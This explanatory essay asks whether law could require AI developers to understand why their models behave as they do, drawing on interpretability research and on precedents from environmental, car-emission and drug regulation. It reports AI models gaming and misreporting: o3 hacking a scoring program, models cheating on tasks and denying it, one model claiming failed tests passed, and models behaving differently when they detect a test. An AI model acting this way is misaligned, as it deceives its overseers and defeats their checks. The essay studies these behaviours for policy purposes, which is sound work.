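# Could regulation compel AI developers to understand why their models work?

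## What would it mean for a law to require understanding?

An understanding requirement is a legal duty on an AI developer to show that it knows why its model behaves as it does, and not only how it behaves in tests. The developers in question are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These companies can measure in great detail what their models do, but can explain only a small part of how the models do it. Drug regulation is an obvious precedent because it made manufacturers prove that their products worked, although regulators have approved many drugs whose workings nobody could explain.

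Whether a legal duty to understand AI models makes sense depends on what counts as understanding and what the developer would have to do. Neither is obvious, and both depend on how developers make these models.

### How developers train a model, and why the result is opaque

A language model is a long calculation. It takes in text as numbers, combines them, layer after layer, with billions of stored numbers called weights, and produces a probability for every possible next word. Before training, the weights are random, and so is the output. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text. At each word, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next word slightly more probable. The AI researcher Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, put the number of these small adjustments in the quintillions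 or more. The ChatGPT model of that time had 175 billion weights.

The developer then post-trains the model by showing it examples of helpful conversation, having people rank its answers, and setting it tasks, such as programming problems, that a program can score. The algorithm strengthens whatever led to a high score. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) likens the outcome to a character, the helpful assistant, that the model learns to play. The developer specifies how the character should behave but cannot cover every situation, so the model fills the gaps from what it learned in pretraining.

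Programmers write the functions of ordinary software, but nobody writes down how an AI model should do its tasks. A food delivery app, for example, lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer put that function there. The example comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, who also quotes a colleague's remark that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built".

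A developer can read every number in a model's weights and rerun every step of the calculation behind a given answer. In one sense, this is a perfect account of the output, but a person cannot use it. It has billions of unlabelled steps, and no programmer chose any of them for a reason that one could look up. Russell called such systems black boxes for this reason, even though developers can inspect them. So beyond access to the weights, understanding has to mean having an accurate description of the calculation that is short enough to reason with.

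### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the search for such descriptions in the computations inside a model. Single artificial neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. A model seems to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the concepts overlap. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out a step of the computation.

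In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, to finish the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin". It could have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or memorised a similar sentence. The researchers built a stand-in for the model that was easier to interpret, with 30 million features in place of its neurons, and traced which features fed into which. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", and that a shortcut operated alongside this two-step route.

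This was still a hypothesis about the stand-in, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave an answer that was not a capital. When they suppressed Texas and activated the California features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland, it answered Sacramento. The example is favourable, since the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but it gives an idea of what an explanation of a model's internal workings looks like.

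A behavioural evaluation judges a model by its outputs alone. It might ask for the capitals of fifty states and count the right answers, but a perfect score would not show whether the model works through the state or has memorised the list. Safety tests often take this form. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), a public record of such tests, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. A customer would want to know that figure, but it does not explain why the model cheats in those runs and not in the other 92%.

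### Four meanings of "understanding"

A developer who claims to understand its model could mean at least four things by it:

1. It can predict behaviour, that is, say beforehand what the model will do in a given kind of situation, and how often.
2. It can explain one output, that is, say why this input led to that answer.
3. It can describe the internal mechanism, the features and circuits that produce a type of behaviour.
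4. It knows which part of training produced a trait.

It is possible to have one of these without the others. For example, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 instead wrote code that searched the running scoring system for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled the step that the scorer needed to time it properly, so it seemed to run almost infinitely fast. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task.

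METR could predict the behaviour to some extent. In one large collection of tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs, while on one task from another collection it cheated in every run. But METR could only guess why the second collection drew so much more cheating, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring program there, the tasks were harder, or the surrounding software differed. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a test of eight newer models on twenty tasks, supports a rule of thumb that harder tasks tend to draw cheating from more models. Someone could apply that rule without knowing what goes on inside any of the models.

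METR could also partly explain the single output, because comments in o3's code described the trick. When asked ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered no every time, so it is unlikely to have innocently misread the task. Models are not always this open about cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked.

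To find the mechanism, researchers have to look inside the model. Researchers at Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a pattern of activity that corresponds to the concept of desperation, though they don't claim that the model feels anything. On coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet, the pattern rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the cheat had passed the tests. The model cheated more when the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern, which is evidence that the pattern helps cause the cheating.

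Even a mechanism that has been tested may not be much use for predicting what a model will do. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, derived a similar pattern from stories about everyday tasks going badly, none of which involved cheating, and then weakened it in an open model, Qwen3.6-27B. On one impossible coding task, the cheating rate fell from 97% to 39%. Yet in 73% of the runs without cheating, the pattern had at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated, so an observer could not tell from the level alone which run was about to cheat. In a second model, GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was strong in failing runs whether or not the model ended up cheating. Weakening the pattern much further in Qwen stopped the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model then kept reporting that failed tests had passed.

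The remaining question is how the behaviour arose in training. METR took o3's cheating as a sign that o3 had learned to cheat for reward during training, which is plausible but remains an inference from its conduct in tests. OpenAI has since traced a different trait to its origin in training. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why OpenAI's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins. A "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The reward meant to encourage that personality favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, and the habit then spread to answers given without the setting. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. Its account does not describe any features or circuits inside the models, and OpenAI did not need to describe them to get rid of the goblins.

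### Why deception makes the difference matter

Predicting a model's behaviour would be enough for many purposes, provided that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. That is a fair assumption for arithmetic but may not be for honesty, because an honest model and one that behaves honestly only when tested will produce the same test results. Amodei compares testing for deceit through outward behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. One may learn something from how they answer, but nobody would rely on it. Some models can already distinguish evaluations from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

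Suppose one model in ten is deceptive, honest models always pass a test, and deceptive ones pass it 95% of the time because they usually recognise it. The chance that a model which has passed is deceptive is then 0.095/0.995, or about 9.5%, barely below the 10% before the test. If deceptive models passed only one time in ten, a pass would lower that chance to about 1%. The value of a clean record therefore depends on how well a deceptive model could fake it, and more tests of the same kind do little to establish how well it could.

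Training can make cheating harder to detect. METR warns that penalising every detected cheat will discourage cheating somewhat, but will also reward cheating that the detector misses. A fall in detected cheating could then mean either that the model cheats less or that more of its cheating goes undetected. Evidence from inside a model is attractive because it does not depend on what the model writes. In some of Anthropic's runs, the desperation pattern pushed the model towards cheating while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. How reliable such evidence is, and whether it could bear legal weight, are separate questions.

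### Four duties a law could impose

A statute that told developers to "understand their models" would also have to specify what they must do. The lightest duty is to disclose what they already know. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found that the United States has no broad legal requirement for developers to make even dangerous model behaviour public. Disclosure alone also produces no new knowledge. In November 2025, a disclosure duty would have revealed that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but not why, because OpenAI did not yet know.

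A duty to carry out research and report the results would require a developer to look for the cause of a model's behavior. OpenAI did not investigate the goblins for some months because they did not seem alarming, and a research duty would have required it to investigate at once. Such a duty cannot guarantee an answer, though. A developer that searched hard and reported that the cause was still unknown would have complied.

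A duty to explain a failure after it happens is narrower. The investigator can work back from a particular event, which should make the job easier, but the duty may fall on someone who cannot fulfil it. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that under EU law, the organisation that must explain an automated decision often lacks the evidence it needs. The explanation also comes too late if the harm cannot be undone.

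The strictest duty would bar developers from releasing a model until they demonstrate that they understand it. It would have delayed GPT-5.4, which was released with its goblins unexplained. Such a delay would be absurd for goblins, but much less so for a tendency to deceive. Russell told the Senate that, as a general principle, a provider must show that its system meets set criteria before selling it, and "If that's not possible, so be it." He was speaking of safety, not understanding, and he conceded that nobody yet knew how to write a useful criterion for the gravest risks. The duty's effect would also depend heavily on which meaning of understanding the law adopted. If accurate prediction counted, the duty would amount to a testing rule.

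Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now proposes testing. In 2025 he favoured disclosure of safety practices and thought it too early to mandate inspections of model internals, because it was not clear what a law should require companies to do. By June 2026 he had concluded that transparency laws and similar steps "are not enough". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his call for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic's accompanying proposal, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarises it, would require developers to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. A company could meet all of these requirements without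 finding out why its model cheats.

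## How do rules make companies produce knowledge they would not seek on their own?

Companies routinely investigate their own products, mostly because what they learn helps them sell more. No law required OpenAI to trace the source of its goblins. The incentive is weaker when a finding would mainly reveal harm to other people, and sometimes a company does better by not looking. An information-forcing rule makes a company produce or reveal knowledge that it otherwise would not. Environmental law has included such rules for decades, with mixed results.

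### Why a company may prefer not to know

In *Commons Ignorance*, the legal scholar Wagner (2004) explains why polluters and makers of hazardous products avoid studying the harm they may cause. Safety research is expensive and seldom settles the question. Good results do little for sales because buyers cannot check or compare safety claims, and rivals can use published results for free. Bad results also hurt a product more than good results help it. Evidence that a chemical causes cancer in rats damages the product even if its relevance to people is uncertain, while evidence that it does not cause cancer in rats cannot rule out other harms or cancer in people.

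Liability makes this worse. People who sue over an injury generally have to prove that the product caused it, and the company's own research may be the best evidence they can get. A company that did no research has nothing to hand over. Johnson & Johnson received 150 complaints of the more serious kind about its tampons between 1975 and 1980. According to a court that Wagner cites, the company had still not studied whether tampons were related to vaginal infection when the case came to trial. The question was not especially hard, since the US Centers for Disease Control isolated the cause of toxic shock syndrome three to four weeks into its second study.

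Testing too little can also hurt a company. Merrell Dow lost early lawsuits over its drug Bendectin partly because it had done little testing, although later research suggested that the drug caused birth defects extremely rarely, if at all. This risk gives companies some reason to test products they are confident in, but a company that suspects a problem has the least reason to look.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that AI companies have the same incentive. They quote standard legal advice that companies should not put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may find the document. They also point out that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users in 2023. This evidence is weaker than Wagner's for chemicals, and there are counterexamples, such as Anthropic publishing its work on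 desperation and cheating in its own model. But when publication is voluntary, the company chooses what to study and what to publish.

### A worked example

The public can have a much larger interest than a firm in finding faults in the firm's model. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 30% chance of containing a hidden fault. If nobody finds the fault, it has a 20% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, of which the firm bears 10%. The expected harm to society is 0.3 × 0.2 × $10 billion, or $600 million, and the firm's share is $60 million.

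The firm could spend $40 million to study the model first. Assume the study always finds the fault if there is one, and that a $300 million repair removes it. The expected cost is $40 million plus 30% of $300 million, or $130 million.

| | Expected cost to the firm | Expected cost to society, including the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Release without a study | $60 million | $600 million |
| Study, repair any fault, then release | $130 million | $130 million |

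Society would gain $470 million from the study, but the firm would lose $70 million, so the firm does not do it. If the firm were liable for more than about 22% of the harm, it would pay for the study voluntarily. That much liability is hard to impose when victims cannot trace the harm to its source, or when the damage exceeds what the firm could pay.

Requiring only the study would not help much. A firm that found the fault would compare a $300 million repair with a 20% chance of paying $1 billion, an expected cost of $200 million, and leave the fault alone. The rule would have cost $40 million without preventing any harm. The finding has to reach someone who can act on it, such as a regulator or a customer, or the law has to require the repair as well.

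Now suppose that the firm may not release the model until it has done the study and repaired any fault, much as US drug law has required proof of effectiveness before sale since 1962. Staying ignorant now costs the firm everything it would have earned from the model, rather than $60 million. If those earnings are $1 billion, the firm will spend $130 million. If they are only $100 million, it will drop the model, which it would have released without the rule. Dropping the model still leaves society better off than releasing it unstudied, unless users would have gained more than $500 million from it.

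This works only if the study can find the fault. If no study could, a firm required to run one would spend $40 million, find nothing and release the model anyway. The expected harm would still be $600 million, and a clean report might make people less careful. If the firm instead had to prove that there was no fault, it would be unable to, and the rule would amount to a ban. A ban may be right for a sufficiently dangerous model, but it produces no knowledge unless it prompts someone to invent a better study.

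The realistic case for AI is probably in between, since current methods explain some of a model's behaviour but miss a great deal. In the example, a study that finds only some of the faults is worth its cost to society if it finds more than about 8% of them. So even a poor method can be worth requiring, provided that nobody takes a clean result as proof of safety.

### Penalty defaults

The conditional release in the example is a penalty default, a harsh rule that applies unless the company acts to escape it. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined the term for contract law in 1989, as Karkkainen (2006) recounts in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*. Their main example was an 1854 English case in which a shipper delivered a mill's replacement crankshaft late, and the miller sued for the profits lost while the mill stood idle. The court held that a shipper does not owe such losses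 unless he knew of the special circumstances. Customers with a lot to lose therefore have to tell the shipper in advance, when he can still take more care or charge more.

Karkkainen extends the idea to regulation, pointing out that a penalty default can make a company produce new information as well as reveal what it already has. That matters for AI because developers, like regulators, often do not know why the models work.

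His model case is California's Proposition 65, which voters adopted in 1986. Businesses must give a "clear and reasonable" warning to anyone they expose to a listed carcinogen, or face penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. A business is exempt only if it proves that a lifetime of exposure would cause no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people. When plaintiffs sued dentists over the mercury in fillings, the court required the dentists to prove that there was no significant risk, even though the plaintiffs had offered no evidence of harm.

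A state agency can end this uncertainty by setting a numerical limit for a chemical, below which no warning is needed. Companies have reason to withhold data that might lead to a limit under conventional regulation, but under Proposition 65 they wanted limits, so they helped the agency and supplied data. California set nearly 300 limits, much faster than it would have under conventional regulation. David Roe, a co-author of the law, credits it with an 85% fall in the state's airborne carcinogen emissions between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50% nationally, though other rules and changing industry habits complicate the comparison. Critics consider the law draconian, and similar bills failed in five other states.

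A penalty default has little effect if nobody expects the government to enforce it. The US Endangered Species Act prohibits landowners from harming listed species, which includes damaging their habitat. Since 1982 landowners have been able to obtain an exemption by producing a conservation plan, but for years few did. Plans were expensive, and landowners who damaged habitat without one were unlikely to be caught. In the 1990s the Interior Secretary, Bruce Babbitt, made the threat of enforcement credible, beginning with a songbird whose listing put development across much of southern California at risk. By September 2001 landowners and officials had negotiated more than 360 plans covering 30 million acres. To get approval, landowners had to supply detailed data on the land and the species living there.

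Companies may also avoid a rule in ways that produce less knowledge than regulators intended. US federal agencies have to write a long environmental impact statement before any project that would significantly affect the environment. Many agencies add measures that bring a project's expected impact just below "significant", which lets them write a much shorter assessment. Karkkainen thinks this may well benefit the environment, but the agency then proceeds without the full study. AI developers could respond similarly to an understanding requirement by keeping models just below the threshold that triggers it, which might make the models safer but would not help anyone understand them better.

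### Chemicals and pesticides

Chemical regulation shows how much depends on whether companies must test by default or regulators must first justify requiring tests. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, companies could generally keep selling existing chemicals without testing them. To require tests, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first had to make a case that a chemical might be dangerous or that exposure to it was substantial, often without the data the tests would have supplied. Wagner reports that in 1984 more than 38,000 toxic substances in commerce, or 80% of the total, had undergone no toxicity testing. In the late 1990s the Environmental Defense Fund estimated that 71% of the chemicals produced in the largest volumes lacked basic safety data. The EPA put the figure at roughly half, and the industry's trade association put it at a third.

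Congress amended the act in 2016. The EPA can now order tests more easily, and it has to reach a conclusion about the risk of each new chemical before a company may start making it. For chemicals already on the market, the agency still has to take the initiative. It must have at least 20 high-priority chemicals under evaluation at a time, out of the tens of thousands in commerce.

Under the European Union's REACH regulation of 2006, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance per year must register it and supply safety data before selling it, even if the regulator has no reason to suspect harm. This principle is known as "no data, no market". The data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Volume is a crude guide to danger, but officials can use it to set requirements before they know a chemical's effects.

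US pesticide law has long worked similarly. To sell a pesticide, a company must register it, which requires submitting test results. For products already on sale, the EPA can demand further tests through a "data call-in" and suspend the registration if the company fails to comply. Like the firm with the $100 million model, some companies give up marginal products rather than pay for the tests. Yet in 1984 there was still no toxicity information for 38% of pesticides, and only 10% had complete testing. The largest gaps were in products that predated the stricter rules. For toxic substances generally, the share with no toxicity information was 80%. Licensing probably explains part of the difference, though pesticides are designed to be poisonous and would have attracted more scrutiny under any system.

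These rules were most useful where a standard test already existed. Feeding a chemical to rats and counting tumours is an imperfect test, but a regulator can specify it and a laboratory can carry it out. When Wagner was writing, scientists were still arguing about what to measure for effects on hormones or the nervous system, and the law did not require companies to help develop the methods. A rule requiring AI developers to understand their models would face the same problem, because researchers are still working out the methods for doing so.

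### The Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

A law can also demand something that nobody yet knows how to do. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, define technology forcing as a regulator setting a standard that existing technology cannot meet. The best-known case is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by at least 90% from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year (EPA, *Decision of the Administrator*, 1973). A strict limit on nitrogen oxides was to follow a year later.

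Carmakers had a history of underestimating what they could do. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a report for the US Department of Transportation, describes an earlier dispute in California. In March 1964 the car companies told the state they could not install exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices as practical, three of them catalytic converters from outside suppliers. In August the companies announced they could install their own devices for the 1966 model year.

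The 1970 act let the head of the EPA suspend the limits for one year if a carmaker had tried in good faith to meet them and failed. By early 1972 five companies had applied. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* treats the resulting hearings as a way for the EPA to produce knowledge about what was feasible. To get the delay, carmakers had to argue their case in public, where their suppliers could contradict them. Engelhard, which made catalysts, announced that one of its converters had met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles on the road, and later for the full 50,000 that the law required. Ford, its customer, replied that the tests had used lead-free petrol and a special oil that would not be on sale in 1975, and had not followed the official driving cycle.

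The EPA refused the suspension in 1972, but a court ordered new hearings, and in April 1973 the agency granted the extra year. It also set interim limits strict enough to push carmakers towards converters. General Motors, which had gone to court for the delay, soon told Congress that converters were ready. It had invested about $215 million in them, by one estimate, and had its own reasons to oppose the weaker limits that Ford and Chrysler wanted. General Motors fitted converters to all its 1975 cars, Ford to 70% and Chrysler to 75%.

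These converters dealt with carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons but not with nitrogen oxides. A "three-way" converter could remove all three, but only if the engine kept the mixture of air and fuel very close to 14.5 to 1. With more air, the converter stopped removing nitrogen oxides, and with less it stopped removing the other two. Early in 1975 a General Motors vice president called the device "a theoretical possibility". The following year Volvo presented a car with an oxygen sensor in the exhaust that continually corrected the mixture. Bosch had developed the sensor and Engelhard the catalyst. In California's tests the car met every limit in the 1970 act, while American carmakers were still telling Congress that this was impossible. The figures, from Dexter, are in grams per mile:

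| Pollutant | Limit in the 1970 act | Limit after the 1977 amendments | Volvo's result in 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 from 1975 | 0.41 from 1980 | 0.20 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 from 1975 | 3.4 from the early 1980s | 2.8 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 from 1976 | 1.0 from 1981 | 0.17 |

The act failed to meet its deadlines but did much better at making cars cleaner. The hydrocarbon limit came into force five years late, and Congress relaxed the one for nitrogen oxides. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* adds that court disputes had severely hampered enforcement of the act as a whole. Still, the nitrogen oxide limit fell from 3.1 grams per mile in 1975 to 0.07 in 2004, according to Johnson's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016), which considers it unlikely that carmakers would have tackled emissions without regulation.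 Legal Planet's *Weakening Vehicle Standards Ignores Decades of Successful Innovation* (2018) reports a surge of patents in emissions control each time the standards tightened. Cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

Dexter credits regulation but also luck, including rising costs in Sweden that pushed Volvo and Saab to compete through new technology. He leaves open whether the converter's success held back alternatives that might eventually have been better, such as Chrysler's "lean-burn" engine.

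### What the emission limits had going for them

The most important condition was a measurable target, which gave engineers something definite to work towards. Johnson notes that the regulations specified a criterion and a test protocol but left the choice of device to the companies. Anyone with a car and a laboratory could check whether a design passed, so an outsider such as Engelhard could challenge Ford, and their dispute was reduced to details such as the fuel and the driving cycle. A measurable target is not enough if the test differs from real use, as Volkswagen showed decades later with software that fully activated the emission controls only under test conditions.

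It also helped that Congress was betting on companies to finish a known line of research. Catalytic converters were in use on mining machinery and similar equipment in the 1950s, and in 1957 the car industry's researchers had judged them the most promising way to reduce hydrocarbons. The remaining engineering was difficult, and lead had to be removed from petrol because it ruined the catalyst.

Suppliers such as Engelhard also helped the EPA. Engelhard had no other automotive business to protect and stood to gain a large market if the limits held. Without such companies, the EPA would have had to rely much more on what carmakers chose to tell it. The penalty was also credible because it was flexible. Few people would have expected the government to halt most car sales in 1975, but the EPA could impose a one-year delay with stricter interim limits.

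AI has some of these advantages. Interpretability is a known line of research, and independent evaluators such as METR can contradict developers, though they depend on those developers for access. A measurable target is harder to set. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that a rule requiring AI systems to explain their outputs would face several problems: existing methods struggle with the most advanced systems, experts disagree about the methods, and making systems explainable may reduce their accuracy.

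An emission limit regulates what comes out of the exhaust, so carmakers did not have to explain the chemistry to the EPA, and learned as much of it as they needed to pass. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a limit on behaviour, such as a maximum rate of cheating on a standard set of tasks. Developers would then look into the causes of cheating only if that were the cheapest way to reduce it. A law meant to produce understanding needs a test that developers cannot pass without understanding their models.

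## Did drug law require companies to know how their drugs work?

US drug law has never made companies find out how their drugs work. Since 1938 they have had to submit evidence that a new drug is safe, and since 1962 evidence that it is effective. A company with both kinds of evidence can sell a drug even if its mechanism of action, the biochemical process that produces its effect, is unknown. The 1962 requirement still forced companies to produce a great deal of knowledge they hadn't produced before.

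### When ignorance was a defence

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned the interstate sale of adulterated and misbranded drugs, but did not require manufacturers to show that a drug was safe or effective before selling it. In a 1911 case about a product labelled "Dr. Johnson's Cure for Cancer", the Supreme Court held that the act prohibited false statements about a drug's ingredients or identity, but not about what the drug could cure. The next year Congress banned false claims of a cure, but only if the seller intended to defraud the customer.

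*FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, by the historian Junod, shows how hard it was for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to prove such intent. In the 1930s a manufacturer was selling Banbar, a diabetes remedy containing milk sugar and horsetail, and some diabetics took it instead of insulin. The FDA seized the product and charged the maker with fraud. He produced letters from grateful customers, and officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court still ruled for the maker, because he had not meant to deceive anyone. He was better off not having tested Banbar, since a proper test would have shown him that it didn't work and left him without this defence.

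In 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, dissolved the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. It sold the product without testing it on animals or people, and 105 people died, according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the company called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

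Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. Manufacturers now had to submit safety data before selling a new drug, including "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable". However, if the FDA did not respond within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could sell the drug by default. For medical devices, the same act left the whole burden of proof with the government. As *Assessing the Efficacy and Safety of Medical Technologies* explains, the FDA had to prove that a device was dangerous or fraudulent before removing it from the market.

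Under the 1938 act, the FDA had no general power to demand proof that a drug worked, but it kept some worthless cancer and diabetes remedies off the market by classifying them as unsafe.

### What companies offered as evidence

William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, later recalled that the applications of this period were "essentially a bunch of testimonials". A company's representative would give samples to local doctors and ask how they liked the drug. A typical reply was "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

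Such a letter is nearly worthless because patients can recover on a useless drug by chance. Suppose 80% of patients with some illness recover without treatment. The chance that eight patients in a row recover on a useless drug is then 0.8 to the power of eight, or about 17%. If a company sent the drug to 60 doctors and each gave it to eight patients, it could expect about ten of them to report that every patient recovered.

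A controlled trial deals with this by comparing patients who get the drug with similar patients who do not. Assigning patients at random stops doctors from choosing their healthier patients for the new treatment, which would make it look better than it is. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the researchers know who is getting the drug, so their hopes cannot influence the result.

Researchers had worked out much of this before the law required it. The British statistician A. Bradford Hill used random assignment to test streptomycin against tuberculosis and published the results in 1948. Britain could not afford enough of the drug for everyone, which helped justify leaving some patients without it. Hill and his North American colleagues then drew up general criteria for testing drugs. But the method was far from routine. One expert estimated in 1951 that 45% of clinical trials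 had no control group.

Companies had little reason to adopt better testing methods. The American Medical Association had evaluated drugs since 1905, and its journal carried advertisements only for drugs with its seal. In 1955 it ended the programme, and its advertising revenue rose sharply. So companies faced less pressure from voluntary schemes just as the science of testing was improving.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

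In the late 1950s Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry, mainly because he thought patients were paying too much. The companies replied that research was expensive, which led the senators to look at the research. Louis Lasagna, an expert in clinical pharmacology, testified that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find". A former medical director of the drug company Squibb agreed that many products failed during research, but he objected that the companies marketed so many of the failures.

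Kefauver's bill was struggling in Congress when thalidomide became a scandal. Doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere had prescribed this sedative for morning sickness, and thousands of children had been born with missing or shortened limbs. In the United States, the FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it because the company's safety data were insufficient. Even so, the company had distributed it to 1,200 American doctors, and FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) links the drug to 17 births in the country.

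The Washington Post told Kelsey's story in July 1962. The political scientist Carpenter writes in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, that Kefauver's subcommittee had leaked the story to help the bill. Both houses passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed them eight days later.

The thalidomide disaster was a failure of safety, and Kelsey had used the powers of the 1938 act to stop the drug, so it was not an obvious argument for requiring proof that drugs work. The demand for that proof drew on years of criticism of the industry's research, and the disaster gave its supporters the votes. Carpenter therefore gives much of the credit to the FDA and its allies in Congress, who had been seeking wider powers and shaped how the public saw the crisis.

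The amendments required "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect its label claims, drawn from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Junod points out that the first phrase set a fairly low bar, since Congress could have demanded a preponderance of evidence or required new drugs to be better than old ones. The law's strength lay in the second phrase, a last-minute compromise about method, which meant that testimonials no longer counted, no matter how many a company had.

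The amendments also changed what happened if the FDA did nothing:

| Law | What the company had to show before sale | What happened if the FDA did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 act, as amended in 1912 | Nothing | The drug stayed on sale |
| 1938 act | Safety | The company could start selling after 60 days |
| 1962 amendments | Safety and effectiveness | The company could not sell the drug |

The last row is a penalty default, since the company loses the whole market unless it produces the evidence.

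### The review of older drugs

The amendments also required the FDA to check whether the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 were effective. In 1966 the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to make the first assessment. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* gives the total as more than 3,400 drugs. The findings also applied to a larger number of similar products that companies had introduced without approval.

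Thirty panels of experts reviewed the drugs by category, using published research, evidence from the FDA and the manufacturers, and their own experience. They rated each claim for a drug separately, on a scale from effective through "probably" and "possibly" effective to ineffective. They had a further category for combination drugs for which there was no substantial reason to believe that every ingredient contributed.

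Removing the drugs that failed was harder. When the FDA tried to withdraw Panalba, a combination drug made by Upjohn, a court blocked it, and the agency saw that it might have to hold a formal hearing for every drug. So in 1970 it spelled out what the 1962 wording meant. A company would get a hearing only if it could offer positive results from at least two well-controlled clinical studies. Comparison with another treatment or with past patients, instead of a placebo, could be enough, but "uncontrolled studies are not acceptable evidence to support claims of effectiveness".

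Requiring a second trial greatly reduces the role of luck. By the usual statistical convention, a useless drug has about a one in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in a single trial, and about a one in 1,600 chance of appearing beneficial in two independent trials.

By the end of 1971 the FDA had dealt with dozens of requests for hearings and had never found that the manufacturer's data justified one. This result cannot be generalized to all the older drugs, because companies requested hearings only when the FDA proposed to withdraw a product. The FDA was also applying criteria that it had written itself. Still, these companies had a strong incentive to produce two good trials, and apparently none could do so even nine years after the law had changed.

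The review then continued for decades. The FDA issued final decisions on some products as late as April 2022, and a few cases were still open then, including one on amphetamines. Drugs may stay on the market while their cases are open, whereas any delay in producing evidence for a new drug delays its sale. Chemical regulators also faced long delays with products already in use.

### How the requirement spread a method

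Junod writes that in 1962, researchers at the National Institutes of Health and the Veterans Administration knew more about conducting clinical trials than the FDA did. FDA officials learned to judge evidence partly from the review of older drugs.

In 1963 the FDA divided human testing into phases, which remain its basic structure. In phase I, researchers give the drug to a small number of volunteers to find a suitable dose, see how the body processes it and look for immediate side effects. In phases II and III, they test whether it works in larger groups of people with the disease. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2018) notes that the FDA generally interprets "substantial evidence" as two convincing phase III trials, though it can be flexible.

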